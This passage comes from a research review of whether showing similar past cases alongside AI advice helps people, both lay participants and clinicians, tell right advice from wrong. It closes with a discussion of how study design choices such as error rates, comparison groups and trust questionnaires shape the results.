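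The last of these requires the least knowledge from the user. If the screen shows that the system would have cleared two very similar men who both failed their breath tests, the landlord can doubt the system's advice without knowing anything about alcohol.

Chen and colleagues published counts that show how much this signal mattered. The table adds up their counts for the two tasks. Each cell gives the number of right answers before and after the advice.

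| System's record on the two neighbours | When the advice was wrong | When the advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Right about both | 13, then 9, out of 33 | 66, then 87, out of 93 |
| Right about one | 10, then 5, out of 22 | 22, then 27, out of 37 |
| Wrong about both | 15, then 20, out of 23 | No such cases |

When the advice was wrong, people still ended up right 87% of the time if the system had also been wrong about both neighbours, but only 27% of the time if it had been right about both. Part of this gap existed before people saw the advice, since 65% of first answers were right in the first set of cases and 39% in the second. Seeing the advice and neighbours then raised accuracy in the first set and lowered it in the second.

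Two mistakes never appeared with right advice, so they were a reliable warning, but they appeared in only 23 of the 78 decisions with wrong advice. In the other 55, people finished with fewer right answers than they started with.

A single mistake among the two neighbours did not help distinguish wrong advice from right, since it appeared in 28% of decisions with each. It may also have led people to reject right advice. When people first answered wrongly and then received right advice, they switched in 21 of 27 decisions where the system had been right about both neighbours, but in only 5 of 15 where it had been right about just one. This pattern is only suggestive, because the numbers are small and the same people contributed several decisions each.

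People could also reject advice by comparing the cases themselves. The system labelled one person a teacher, but a participant saw that both neighbours were professors whose biographies mentioned the same sort of sophisticated art venue, and correctly decided that this person was a professor too. A neighbour that looks unlike the current case can also help. If the system correctly predicted that a slight woman was over the limit and offers her as the precedent for a large man, the landlord can see that her result is weak evidence about his.

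That kind of comparison takes some knowledge of the subject. Chen and colleagues expected neighbours to be especially useful to people who knew little, because the system's record gave them another way to spot errors. The five participants who had done worst alone, averaging 43.8%, reached 70.0% with neighbours and 52.5% with feature weights. Some improvement was likely anyway, because people chosen for a bad first round tend to do better in a second. That would not explain why the same five did so much better with neighbours than with feature weights, but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

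Participants did not always recognise what had helped them. Eleven preferred feature weights and ten preferred neighbours, but seven of those who preferred feature weights had made better decisions with neighbours.

### When the neighbour hides the error

Suppose a customer has been drinking from a hip flask and nobody has recorded it. The system clears him and shows two men with the same recorded drinks, food and length of stay, both of whom passed their tests. The two men's records are true, they closely resemble his, and the system was right about both men, so everything on the screen supports the wrong advice.

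Wrong advice often comes with similar cases that the system judged correctly, because systems often make mistakes on cases that look ordinary in their records. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 33 of the 78 decisions with wrong advice came with two neighbours that the system had judged correctly. In Kenny and colleagues' handwriting experiment, described earlier, similar digits made the network's misreadings seem slightly more correct.

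Neighbours can also lead people to distrust correct advice. Casolin and colleagues cite another bird experiment, by Morrison and colleagues (2024), in which examples that disagreed with the system's suggestion were particularly deceptive. They infer that participants may have used the match between examples and suggestion to decide whether to trust it. This test works when a mismatch means the system is wrong, but it leads to under-reliance when the suggestion is right and the retrieved example is poor.

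How a system works limits which warnings it can give. In the simplest pub system, the advice is the nearest neighbour's outcome, so the two always match. To show whether the system is reliable for similar customers, the program would have to hide that neighbour's outcome, predict it from the remaining records and report whether the prediction was right. A neural network can be wrong about a case in its training data, but it rarely will be if it has almost memorised those data. Neighbours drawn from the training data would then make the network look reliable even for customers it advises badly. Neighbours drawn from records not used in training would give a fairer picture.

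### Does this explain the other experiments?

The remaining experiments with lay people, all from before 2025, gave mixed results. Wang and Yin compared several kinds of explanation in *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), using two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years and identifying the main type of forest cover on a piece of land. According to Schemmer and colleagues, examples did not affect people's accuracy, whether the advice was right or wrong.

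Chen and colleagues think the choice of examples was responsible. Wang and Yin showed only cases that the model had predicted correctly, so users could never see an error on a similar case. One example had the same prediction as the current case and the other had a different prediction. In the pub example, users would see Aidan, who failed his test, and Colm, who passed, with the system right about both. Chen and colleagues also suspect that some examples were not very similar to the current case, which would have made comparison harder. Their explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing both sets of results, and nobody has directly compared the two selection methods.

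Yang and colleagues' 2020 study of leaf identification is more favourable. Schemmer and colleagues record a positive effect on what the study called "appropriate trust" and this report calls appropriate reliance. But Schemmer and colleagues list the explanations as feature importance, while Ford and colleagues describe them as displays of examples, so this small study is uncertain support for similar cases.

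Participants in the mushroom studies had to decide whether a mushroom was edible or poisonous, a task with higher imagined stakes. Humer and colleagues compared kinds of explanation in 2022. According to Casolin and colleagues, showing which parts of the picture had influenced the system made no significant difference, while examples helped people identify wrong advice but did not help with right advice. This fits the idea that neighbours work by exposing errors. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Trust and Human Behavior in a High-Risk Decision Task* (2023), Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues found that people made better decisions with explanations than without. But the explanations combined examples with highlighted pictures, so the study cannot show which helped.

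In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen compared nearest images with heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that most influenced the system. Participants had to accept or reject a system's labels for photographs, and heatmaps were no more effective than nearest images. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the system alone. In their 2022 study, described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues found that people rejected wrong labels most accurately when the display marked the matching patches in each neighbour. In Casolin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the group that saw neighbours with highlighting had the lowest RSR. The patches linked one part of the bird to the corresponding part of its neighbour, which may have made a false match easier to spot. With coloured pixels on each picture, viewers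 have to work out which parts correspond.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed work up to 2025 and, based on three papers, list example-based explanations among those that have no effect on appropriate reliance. This is a fair summary of the average effect, but the average can combine displays that expose errors with displays that hide them, so designers choosing between the two need separate results for each.

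### Would neighbours that look more similar help?

A neural network may treat two pictures as close neighbours even though a person sees little resemblance. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried to correct this in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*. They showed people one picture and asked which of two others was more like it. They then trained one network both to predict the right label and to place pictures close together when people had judged them similar. They used the distances inside this network to measure similarity.

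In the pub, this would mean showing the landlord tonight's customer with Aidan and Colm and asking whether Aidan or Colm was more like that customer. From many such answers, the program would learn how much a difference in food or length of stay matters to the landlord. It would also learn his mistakes. If he believes big men can drink as much as they like, he will see two big men as similar whatever they drank. Also training the network to predict the test results limits this problem, because a similarity measure based only on his opinion would predict them badly.

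Liu and colleagues tested the measure on pictures of butterflies and moths and on chest X-rays. People found the neighbours it chose more similar to the current picture than those an ordinary network chose, and they classified the pictures more accurately with its help.

People could become more accurate because they judge the advice better, or because a system that is usually right persuades them more often. Liu and colleagues' displays help to separate these explanations. One showed the nearest picture from each category, such as the most similar butterfly and the most similar moth, so it did not favour either answer. If people do better with that display, persuasion is unlikely to be the reason. Another paired the nearest picture from the predicted category with a very different picture from the other category, which makes the prediction look stronger than the evidence may justify. A similarity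 measure closer to human judgement would make that display more persuasive whether the prediction was right or wrong.

The measure therefore seems likely to help people who use the cases to reach their own answer. It is less clear whether it would help them judge advice they have already received. A neighbour that looks more similar gives people more reason to doubt the advice if its outcome contradicts it, but also more reason to trust the advice if its outcome agrees. A study would need to report RAIR and RSR separately for the ordinary measure and the more human one to show which effect is larger.

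### Newer evidence from language models

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested language models' fluent prose explanations on visual puzzles and on logic questions from an American law school admission test. Each group of 20 people answered ten questions with advice that was right six times. The researchers did not collect people's answers before showing them the advice, so they reported agreement with right advice and "error recovery", the share of wrong advice that people rejected in favour of the correct answer.

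| | Agreed with right advice | Recovered from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles, probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic, advice alone | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic, language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic, probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, the recovery rate was lowest with the language model's explanations, though the differences between displays were not significant (p = 0.055). On the logic questions, the rates for both right and wrong advice were highest with these explanations. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for recovery and overall accuracy on the logic questions, so one may be a misprint, but accuracy was much higher with the explanations (72.5%) than with advice alone (48.5%).

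This is probably because a reader can check a written argument about a logic question line by line against the question. A description of a visual pattern is harder to check and may sound just as convincing when it is wrong. Whether past cases help may also depend on the task. The landlord can check whether two men drank the same amount, but he may struggle to check whether two birds have the same kind of beak.

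Even with the best display, people left more than half of the wrong advice uncorrected. None of the displays included a past case, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing one would have helped people correct more of it.

People who consult evidence may also trust the system less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on a system, a form of trust, with how they made decisions. Those who reported relying on it more agreed with its advice more often, but their attitudes accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. People who used the system's explanations tended to report more reliance on it, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less. This correlation does not show whether looking at evidence makes people more sceptical or whether sceptical people are more likely to look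 at it.

If a past case works as evidence, users' trust could fall while their decisions improve, but this depends on their being able to check the case. A language model could retrieve Aidan's record and write a fluent paragraph about why it supports the advice. The landlord would do better to read the record first, because the breath test result is the only part of the screen the model did not write.

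## Do the findings hold for clinicians?

Clinicians tend to rate the cases of similar past patients as useful, but the experiments so far are too small or too limited to show that seeing them improves diagnosis. The most direct test, from 2024, found a gain of about two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

A doctor can question a past case in ways that the landlord can't. She knows which features matter, so she can dismiss a past patient who matches her own patient in age and sex but had a different operation. She can also doubt the recorded outcome, because a diagnosis in an old file, unlike a breath test reading, may only be another doctor's opinion. This knowledge should protect her from misleading cases, but it also makes it easier to explain away a good one that contradicts her.

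Experts may also gain less from an explanation. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, describe a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which 223 doctors read x-rays with or without marks that explained the advice. The marks made emergency and internal medicine doctors more accurate (p = 0.042) but had no significant effect on radiologists (p = 0.12). A similar patient is harder to use as an explanation than a mark on the image, however, because the doctor has to judge the resemblance.

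### What the 2026 review counted as an example

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical-imaging systems. Thirty-seven used heatmaps or other displays of which features influenced the system. Eleven used examples, which the reviewers conclude gave the most consistently positive results. They suggest that examples make clinicians compare alternatives, whereas a heatmap lets them look passively at a highlighted area.

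The evidence for heatmaps is weak. In a 2024 study of 35 neurosurgeons, a system's predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. But we can infer little from this about explanations that show similar patients, because the eleven studies of example-based explanations tested several different things.

Ud Din and colleagues treat a 2022 experiment by Mertes and colleagues as the strongest evidence for examples. The experiment randomly assigned 118 people to one of three explanations, and those who saw counterfactual images reported more trust and satisfaction than those who saw either of two kinds of highlighting. A program generates these images, so they do not show past patients. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were not medical experts, but they still include the study in a review of what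 clinicians think.

They also rely on two experiments by Federico Cabitza's group in Milan. In the 2025 experiment, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and their accuracy improved. That improvement may have come more from seeing both sides than from seeing examples. The 2024 experiment did use similar patients as examples.

The review's table of methods lists counterfactuals five times, prototypes three times and influential training examples twice, but has no row for retrieved similar patients. In a 2024 study of six clinicians, prototypes raised confidence for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this unfavourable result in their section on heatmaps, which makes the record of example-based methods look better than it is.

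Small samples are a problem throughout these studies, which had a median of ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because they gave that rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians. They warn that the studies differ too much for a formal comparison between kinds of explanation. They also describe the improvement in the 2024 Milan experiment, from 78.8% to 80.9%, as significant, although the original paper reports p = 0.53.

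### Similar x-rays instead of a verdict

In *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), 16 orthopaedic doctors looked for spinal fractures in 18 x-rays. Ten were specialists and six were residents, who are still training. For each x-ray, the doctor first gave a diagnosis. A program then showed three past x-rays with known diagnoses: the two most similar ones with the diagnosis the doctor had just given, and the most similar one with the opposite diagnosis. The doctor then gave a final answer.

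Cabitza and colleagues used past cases to replace the program's advice on whether there was a fracture, rather than to explain it. They worry that doctors who receive a ready-made answer will follow it uncritically and gradually lose their skill. Without advice, doctors could not over-rely on it, but the cases could still mislead them.

The doctors made 288 diagnoses and changed only 16 of them. Eleven changes corrected a mistake and five introduced one, so errors fell from 61 to 55. The published test treats the answers before and after as separate groups. A test of the 16 changes alone would suit the design better, but a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would still occur by chance about one time in five. Cabitza and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect this small would take about 6,000 diagnoses. They also report a significant result on a broader measure of the tool's impact,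 which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The specialists and residents responded differently. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| | Specialists | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 180 | 108 |
| Right before seeing similar x-rays | 137 (76%) | 90 (83%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 10 | 1 |
| Right answers abandoned | 2 | 3 |
| Right after seeing similar x-rays | 145 (81%) | 88 (81%) |

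Six of the ten specialists improved but none of the residents did, even though the residents rated the similar x-rays as significantly more useful (p = 0.010). Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the residents stuck to their first answers, perhaps after trying harder, since they took about 15% longer. The residents also had fewer mistakes to correct, 18 against the specialists' 43. The numbers are too small to show that similar cases help only experienced doctors, but they don't support the paper's suggestion that less experienced readers benefit more.

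Doctors' confidence rose about twice as often as it fell. The display alone may have caused this, because two of the three x-rays it showed always matched the doctor's first answer. A doctor who diagnosed a fracture saw two fractured spines and one healthy one, and would have seen the reverse if she had called the same x-ray healthy. The majority reflected her own opinion and was not new evidence about the patient. Showing one x-ray for each diagnosis would avoid this.

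The matched x-rays could help or mislead a doctor, depending on how good the match was. For two difficult fractures, the program found past patients with the same break at the front upper corner of a vertebra. For another patient, whose fracture was hard to see on a plain x-ray, the most similar past patients had no fracture, which could have led a doctor to miss it. A healthy patient's closest match did have a fracture, which might have led a doctor to order an unnecessary scan. These interpretations come from two of the paper's authors, who had helped design the tool, so they illustrate how doctors might reason, not what the 16 participants thought.

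Tschandl and colleagues tested several kinds of decision support in a 2020 experiment on diagnosing skin cancer. One display gave a probability for each possible diagnosis, another gave only the probability that the growth was malignant, and a third showed similar images with known diagnoses. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that only the probabilities for each diagnosis made people more accurate than they were without support.

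This is evidence against using similar images as a substitute for a prediction, at least when the prediction is good. A list of probabilities shows the doctor how the system weighs each diagnosis, which she would have to work out herself from a set of images. The list also makes it easier to follow the system's advice when it is wrong, which is what Cabitza and colleagues wanted to prevent. Neither experiment tested showing a doctor a prediction and then a similar patient to explain it.

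### Past patients who confused oncologists

In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) studied a prototype that estimates the risk that early-stage lung cancer will return after treatment and presents past patients alongside the estimate. Ten oncologists at a Madrid hospital thought aloud as they looked at the screen. For one patient, they first saw a relapse risk of 61%, then a table that added a few past patients as an explanation. Seven of the ten said the past patients confused or misled them, and only three understood the idea behind the explanation.

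The prototype chose patients from the training data whom its developers call "influential". Anjara and colleagues also describe these patients as clinically similar to the current one, but influential training examples need not be similar. The study is therefore an imperfect test of nearest-neighbour explanations, though it does show how clinicians react when they expect a comparable patient and don't get one.

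In the more complicated of the two cases, one oncologist rejected the past patient outright because the treatment and type of surgery were different, and thought the two predictions should differ greatly as well. In the pub study by Gates and colleagues, lay people also seemed to find less similar cases less convincing, but they had only five facts to compare. An oncologist can reject a comparison because of one fact that a lay person might consider minor.

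Several participants also misunderstood where the prediction came from. The model had learned from the records of more than 1,000 patients, and the screen showed this, but some oncologists thought the 61% might come from the two or three example patients displayed. One said it would be very difficult to predict a relapse from so few, a sound objection if the model had worked that way. The explanation made the prediction seem to rest on weaker evidence than it did.

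Some reactions were positive. One oncologist said the table clearly showed what the patients had in common and how they differed, but thought it more useful for research than for daily work. Six of the ten could not see the system fitting into their working day, though four of those six said they would use it if the developers made changes.

The study is limited because the oncologists all worked in the same department, most of them spoke in English rather than their native Spanish, and they saw static mock-ups for less than 20 minutes. None of them saw a different explanation for comparison or made a treatment decision. The study can show that clinicians misread this display, but not that they would misread a well-chosen nearest neighbour.

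### Following advice without trusting it

Gomez and colleagues measured both trust and decisions in 2024. They asked 121 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely to diagnose strep throat from symptoms and a photograph. For the first four patients, participants used the Centor Score, a familiar rule that estimates the chance of strep from a patient's age and symptoms. For the next four, they saw a prediction that they believed came from an AI system, with one of three kinds of supporting information.

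One group saw figures for the system's accuracy. A second saw how much each of four signs, such as redness and pus, contributed to the prediction. The third saw four other throat photographs. Two resembled the current one and had the predicted diagnosis, and the other two had the opposite diagnosis.

| | Centor Score | Accuracy figures | Weights for signs | Other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
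| Agreed with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Understanding, out of 7 | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |
| Uninfected patients sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

Participants agreed with the AI system more often than with the Centor Score, even though they said they trusted it less. The drop in trust was significant for the accuracy figures and the weights, but small and not significant for the photographs (p = 0.325). Trust did not differ significantly between the three AI displays (p = 0.59), so these results don't show that photographs preserve trust better than the other two.

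The gap in agreement is also less striking than it looks. The AI system labelled each patient positive or negative, whereas the Centor Score gave the infected patients an 11–17% chance of infection. For these patients, Gomez and colleagues counted participants as agreeing with the score only if they diagnosed an infection. A clinician who reads "15%" and concludes that the patient is probably not infected has arguably followed the score, but the study counted that as disagreement.

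The tests participants ordered suggest that some doubted the AI system even when they accepted its diagnosis. Those who saw accuracy figures or weights sent significantly more uninfected patients for a confirmatory test than they had with the Centor Score. The increase was not significant for those who saw the photographs (p = 0.103). A clinician can record "negative", as the system advises, and still order a test in case the system is wrong. If a study measured only agreement, this clinician would appear to rely on the system fully.

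Participants who saw the photographs agreed with the advice more often than those who saw the weights (p = 0.004) and correctly identified more of the uninfected patients (90% against 65%). But the system was a mock-up whose advice was always right, so the photographs could have produced these results simply by making people more compliant. The researchers also picked the similar photographs by hand and reused the same few for the opposite diagnosis, so the study did not test how well a similarity measure finds comparable patients. And because nobody saw the AI system's advice on its own, the photographs may have added nothing to it.

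Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Naiseh and colleagues that gave 41 doctors and pharmacists correct and incorrect recommendations about chemotherapy prescriptions, with several kinds of explanation. Participants found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than the other kinds. Explanations in general made them more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them spot the incorrect ones. In an earlier study by the same team, some prescribers skipped the explanations, while others used them only to confirm what they already thought.

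Rosenbacke and colleagues found ten studies, published up to March 2023, that measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Explanations raised trust in five, had no significant effect in three and had mixed effects in the two by Naiseh's team. This is roughly what one would expect if the effect depends on the explanation, but every study had at least a moderate risk of bias. The experiments with lay participants described earlier had similarly mixed results for reliance.

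### What should a past patient's record include?

No experiment has shown clinicians the same past patient with and without a particular piece of information, so the best guide is clinicians' complaints and where the retrieved cases went wrong.

The record should say how doctors established the diagnosis. In the Milan experiment, one fracture was so hard to see on a plain x-ray that in practice a doctor would need a CT or MRI scan to confirm it. If the program retrieves a similar spinal x-ray labelled "no fracture", that label is real evidence if a scan confirmed it. But if the label came from someone reading the x-ray, the past patient may have had the same hidden fracture. Recording the reader's confidence may not resolve this uncertainty. Cabitza and colleagues found that confident diagnoses were more often right (a correlation of 0.48), but an earlier study by the same group, with 13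 radiologists, found no link between confidence and accuracy.

Treatment history also matters, at least when the system predicts what will happen to a patient. The oncologist who rejected the past patient did so because of treatment and surgery. Another complained that the entries were too vague to use. "Cardiopathy", for example, could mean a serious heart condition or a well-controlled irregular heartbeat, and "smoker" did not show how much the patient smoked. A similarity measure that counts two patients with "cardiopathy" as a match may pair people whom a doctor would never compare.

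The display should also show why the system rated the two patients as similar. The oncologists wanted to know which features mattered most to the prediction, but the table listed many features in no order of importance. Cabitza and colleagues instead chose the similarity measure that had best matched people's judgements in an earlier study. That makes the choice of past patients more likely to seem sensible, but it doesn't show the doctor whether the program matched the fracture or just the general shape of the spine.

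Even a complete record describes only one patient. Several oncologists wanted to know how many patients the prediction was based on and how accurate the model was (68% on patients it had not seen before). Without those figures, a doctor can't tell whether the past patient is typical or an exception.

Some oncologists also wanted to see how the risk would change with different treatments. A past patient who had chemotherapy can't show what would have happened without it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of critical-care clinicians, participants often chose between plausible treatments by looking at the predicted outcome of each, or at what most other clinicians had done. For one patient, many were unsure whether to give fluids or drugs that raise blood pressure. Those who saw that most of their peers had not given the drugs all chose fluids.

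A group of similar patients could let a doctor compare treatments, which a single nearest neighbour can't, but only if enough of them had each treatment. The doctor would also need to know why each patient was given that treatment. If earlier doctors kept the drugs for their sickest patients, the patients who received only fluids would tend to do better, whichever treatment was best.

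## Which choices in a study's design change its result?

A researcher can make past cases look very helpful or useless by changing what they are compared with, even if every answer stays the same. In the 2024 bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, people who saw two neighbours were 7.3 percentage points more accurate after the advice than before it.

| Compared with | Benefit of the neighbours |
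|---|---|
| People's own answers before any advice | 7.3 points |
| Advice with a highlighted photograph | 3.2 points |
| Advice alone | 0.1 points |

A study can isolate the effect of the neighbours only by including a comparison group that gets the advice alone. If the comparison group gets no advice, the measured effect includes that of the advice, which makes the neighbours look more helpful than they are whenever the advice is useful. The neighbours' effect is also overstated if the comparison group gets another explanation that does harm, as the highlighting may have done. Chen and colleagues' 2023 experiment had no group with advice alone, so its ten-point gain on incomes combines the effects of the advice and the neighbours.

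### One display or several for each person

Showing each participant several displays removes differences between people from the comparison, but it also leads participants to compare the displays with each other. In Binns and colleagues' 2018 experiments, explanation style mattered more when participants saw all four styles than when they saw only one. A landlord who uses one system all year is more like the participants who saw one style.

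For decisions, the bias can go in the opposite direction. A participant who has seen Colm's record next to Aidan's may keep asking who passed, even when the next screen shows only Aidan, which would make the two displays seem more alike than they are. In Gates and colleagues' 2023 study, each participant saw four displays, so their ratings were open to both effects.

### How often should the advice be wrong?

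Suppose each participant judges 20 customers with advice that is right 90% of the time. Each participant then sees two wrong recommendations, so their over-reliance score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A participant who follows wrong advice 30% of the time in the long run has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of rejecting both, so about half of such participants would appear never to over-rely on the advice. With eight wrong recommendations, only about 6% would.

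Relative self-reliance is even harder to measure, because it counts only decisions where the advice is wrong and the person's first answer was right. If people's first answers are right 60% of the time, each person has an average of 1.2 usable decisions, and 16% of people have none.

More participants can make up for this. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 40% to 30%. The standard formula gives the number of decisions needed in each group:

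7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353

One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number from different people. If the correlation between them is 0.2 and each person makes m decisions, the study needs 1 + 0.2(m − 1) times as many decisions as it would if each came from a different person.

| Wrong recommendations per person | People per group if decisions are unrelated | People per group with a correlation of 0.2 |
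|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 20 | 177 | 212 |
| 8 out of 20 | 45 | 106 |

Under the more realistic assumption, raising the error rate from 10% to 40% halves the number of participants needed. But it also changes how much they trust the system. In Ford and colleagues' 2020 experiments, trust was much lower at a 30% error rate than at 3%. At 40%, the researcher is measuring over-reliance among people who have already learned to doubt the system, and will probably find less of it than at 10%.

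Many experiments use advice that is often wrong. The advice was right 62.5% of the time in Chen and colleagues' study and 60% of the time in Cohen and colleagues' 2026 study. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave wrong advice on four of their eight fact-checking claims. These studies are a poor guide to how people treat a system that is right 90% of the time.

The position of the errors matters too. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites work from 2020 and 2022 in which early mistakes made people sceptical and led to under-reliance later. If the two errors come first, they can affect the next 18 decisions, whereas a landlord who sees them last has already seen 18 good recommendations. Giving each person a different random order stops the position of the errors from favouring one display,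 but the researcher should still report early and late decisions separately.

### Which neighbours appear on the screen

A landlord who rejected the advice whenever the neighbouring case's outcome contradicted it would catch six of ten wrong recommendations if six of the neighbouring cases contradicted the advice, and one if only one did. He would behave the same way both times, so the difference would come entirely from the researcher's choice of cases. He would also reject right advice whenever a neighbouring case contradicted it.

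The choice of cases may also explain why Wang and Yin found no benefit from examples in 2021. Studies should therefore report separately how often the neighbours contradicted the advice when it was right and when it was wrong.

People tend to find closer neighbours more convincing. Hand-picked neighbours, like the throat photographs in Gomez and colleagues' 2024 study, may therefore persuade people more than those a program would choose in a real clinic.

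### Feedback, stakes and expertise

A landlord who learns each customer's test result can correct his opinion of the system during the evening. Without feedback, he may follow bad advice all night and still think he did well. Feedback should therefore reduce over-reliance on a poor system and under-reliance on a good one. Wang and Baiocchi cite 2021 work by Jessie Yang and colleagues, who studied how people adjust their trust after each piece of advice, depending on whether it led to a good outcome.

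Participants in the handwriting experiments could see for themselves that a 6 was not a 1, which gave them a kind of feedback. Participants in the 2023 pub study had no such feedback. That difference alone could make trust more sensitive to errors in one study than in the other. None of the past-case experiments described so far gave feedback to some participants but not others.

Low stakes in a study probably exaggerate over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth much more than the effort of checking, which is more true of an email to their boss than of judging a tweet's mood. But a serious topic may not be enough to make people check. Warren and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people clicked on only about 7% of sources, even for health questions. Studies can give participants an actual stake by paying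 them for right answers.

Expertise changes what people notice and how much help they need. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and about 45% of the studies used tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. People who lack expertise tend to rely more on advice as the task gets harder. Testing novices may therefore make a past case look more persuasive than it would be to an oncologist, who can reject it because of one line in the treatment history. In Cabitza and colleagues' 2024 experiment, by contrast, similar x-rays helped some of the specialists and none of the residents, though the numbers were small.

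### Repeated exposure

A landlord may read Aidan's record carefully on the first night but ignore such records by the hundredth. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this kind of change. They define four effects. Invented figures for the landlord's hundredth customer can illustrate them.

| Advice on earlier customers | Advice on this customer | Chance of a right decision |
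|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 60% |
| Never | Yes | 72% |
| Always | Yes | 66% |
| Always | No | 55% |

The immediate effect is the gain from getting advice for the first time, 72 − 60 = 12 points. The habituation effect is the change after long use, 66 − 72 = −6 points. Their sum is the global effect, the difference between always having advice and never having it, 12 − 6 = 6 points. The skilling effect is the difference between a landlord who has just lost the advice and one who never had it, 55 − 60 = −5 points, so the landlord here has become worse at judging customers by himself.

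An experiment that lasts half an hour mostly measures the immediate effect. It overstates the lasting benefit if users become complacent, and understates it if they gradually learn when to trust the system.

When a study switches advice on and off at random for the same person, earlier advice can affect the decisions made without it. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased results if people grow complacent, tire of alerts or slowly learn to use the advice well. They propose randomly assigning people to have advice throughout, to have none, to start at different times or to lose it at different times.

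Their argument rests on mathematics and simulation, and carry-over may sometimes be small. They note that a 2023 study of a judge's decisions found no sign of carry-over, though the test may have been too weak. A researcher studying past cases this way would show the advice throughout and add or remove only the past case.

### Deciding, predicting or preferring

Researchers often replace the real decision with something easier to measure. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested two such substitutes in experiments about the fat content of meals: asking people to predict the system's output, and asking them which explanation they preferred. Both gave a different ranking of the explanations than a task in which people made the decision themselves.

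Users' ability to predict a system's advice can be misleading, because they may still not know whether the advice is right. For example, a landlord who notices that the system always answers "over" above 12 units can predict its advice perfectly without knowing whether 12 is the right limit.

Later studies support the warning, though they don't repeat the full comparison. In Casolin and colleagues' 2024 experiment, neighbours seemed to help people predict the system's suggestions but did not improve their decisions. In 2026, Warren and colleagues compared two kinds of written explanation with a message giving only the verdict and the system's certainty. People rated the written explanations more helpful (3.80 and 3.88 out of 5, against 3.32), but they accepted wrong advice about as often in all three groups (32%, 39% and 36%). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*,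 which contains a later version of the study, reports no significant difference in how often they did so (p = 0.307).

Even the wording of the decision can change what people pay attention to. In a pilot for the same study, participants had to say whether each claim was true, and they often read the evidence and ignored the system. Warren and colleagues then changed the choice to "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research" and set a limit of five minutes per claim, and participants paid more attention to the system. The drawback is that someone who chooses "Do more research" may think the advice is wrong or may just be cautious.

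### How good are trust questionnaires?

In 2023, Gates and colleagues measured trust with one question after each prediction. Ford and colleagues asked eight questions at the end, and Warren and colleagues used ten statements, each rated from 1 to 5.

Several questions are better than one because passing moods and misread words tend to cancel out. Suppose half the variation in answers to a single question reflects people's lasting trust, so that its reliability, r, is 0.5. The reliability of an average of k similar questions is:

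k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single trust question has a reliability of 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives ten comparable questions a combined reliability of 5 ÷ 5.5, or about 0.91. Measurement noise also weakens correlations. If the true correlation between trust and reliance were 0.45, a study would find about 0.32 with one question and 0.43 with ten, even if it measured reliance perfectly.

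A consistent questionnaire can still measure the wrong thing. Researchers validate a questionnaire by checking that it measures the attitude they intend, but that check may not hold in a new setting. The statements in the fact-checking study come from 2002 work by McKnight and colleagues on consumers' trust in websites they might do business with. Warren and colleagues call the result trust and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls it "subjective reliance", but under either name it is a measure of trust because it records what people say.

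Such scores are only loosely related to behaviour. In the fact-checking study, the link between trust and agreement described earlier was a correlation of 0.425. The correlation between trust and using the explanation was 0.26, so trust accounted for only about 7% of the variation in use. People reported their own use by ticking the sources behind each decision, so even this figure doesn't compare trust with observed behaviour.

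A questionnaire alone would have missed a difference in how thoroughly the groups checked the evidence. All three groups reported using the evidence in roughly two thirds of their decisions or slightly more, but 83% of the group without a written explanation opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% and 57% of the other two groups.

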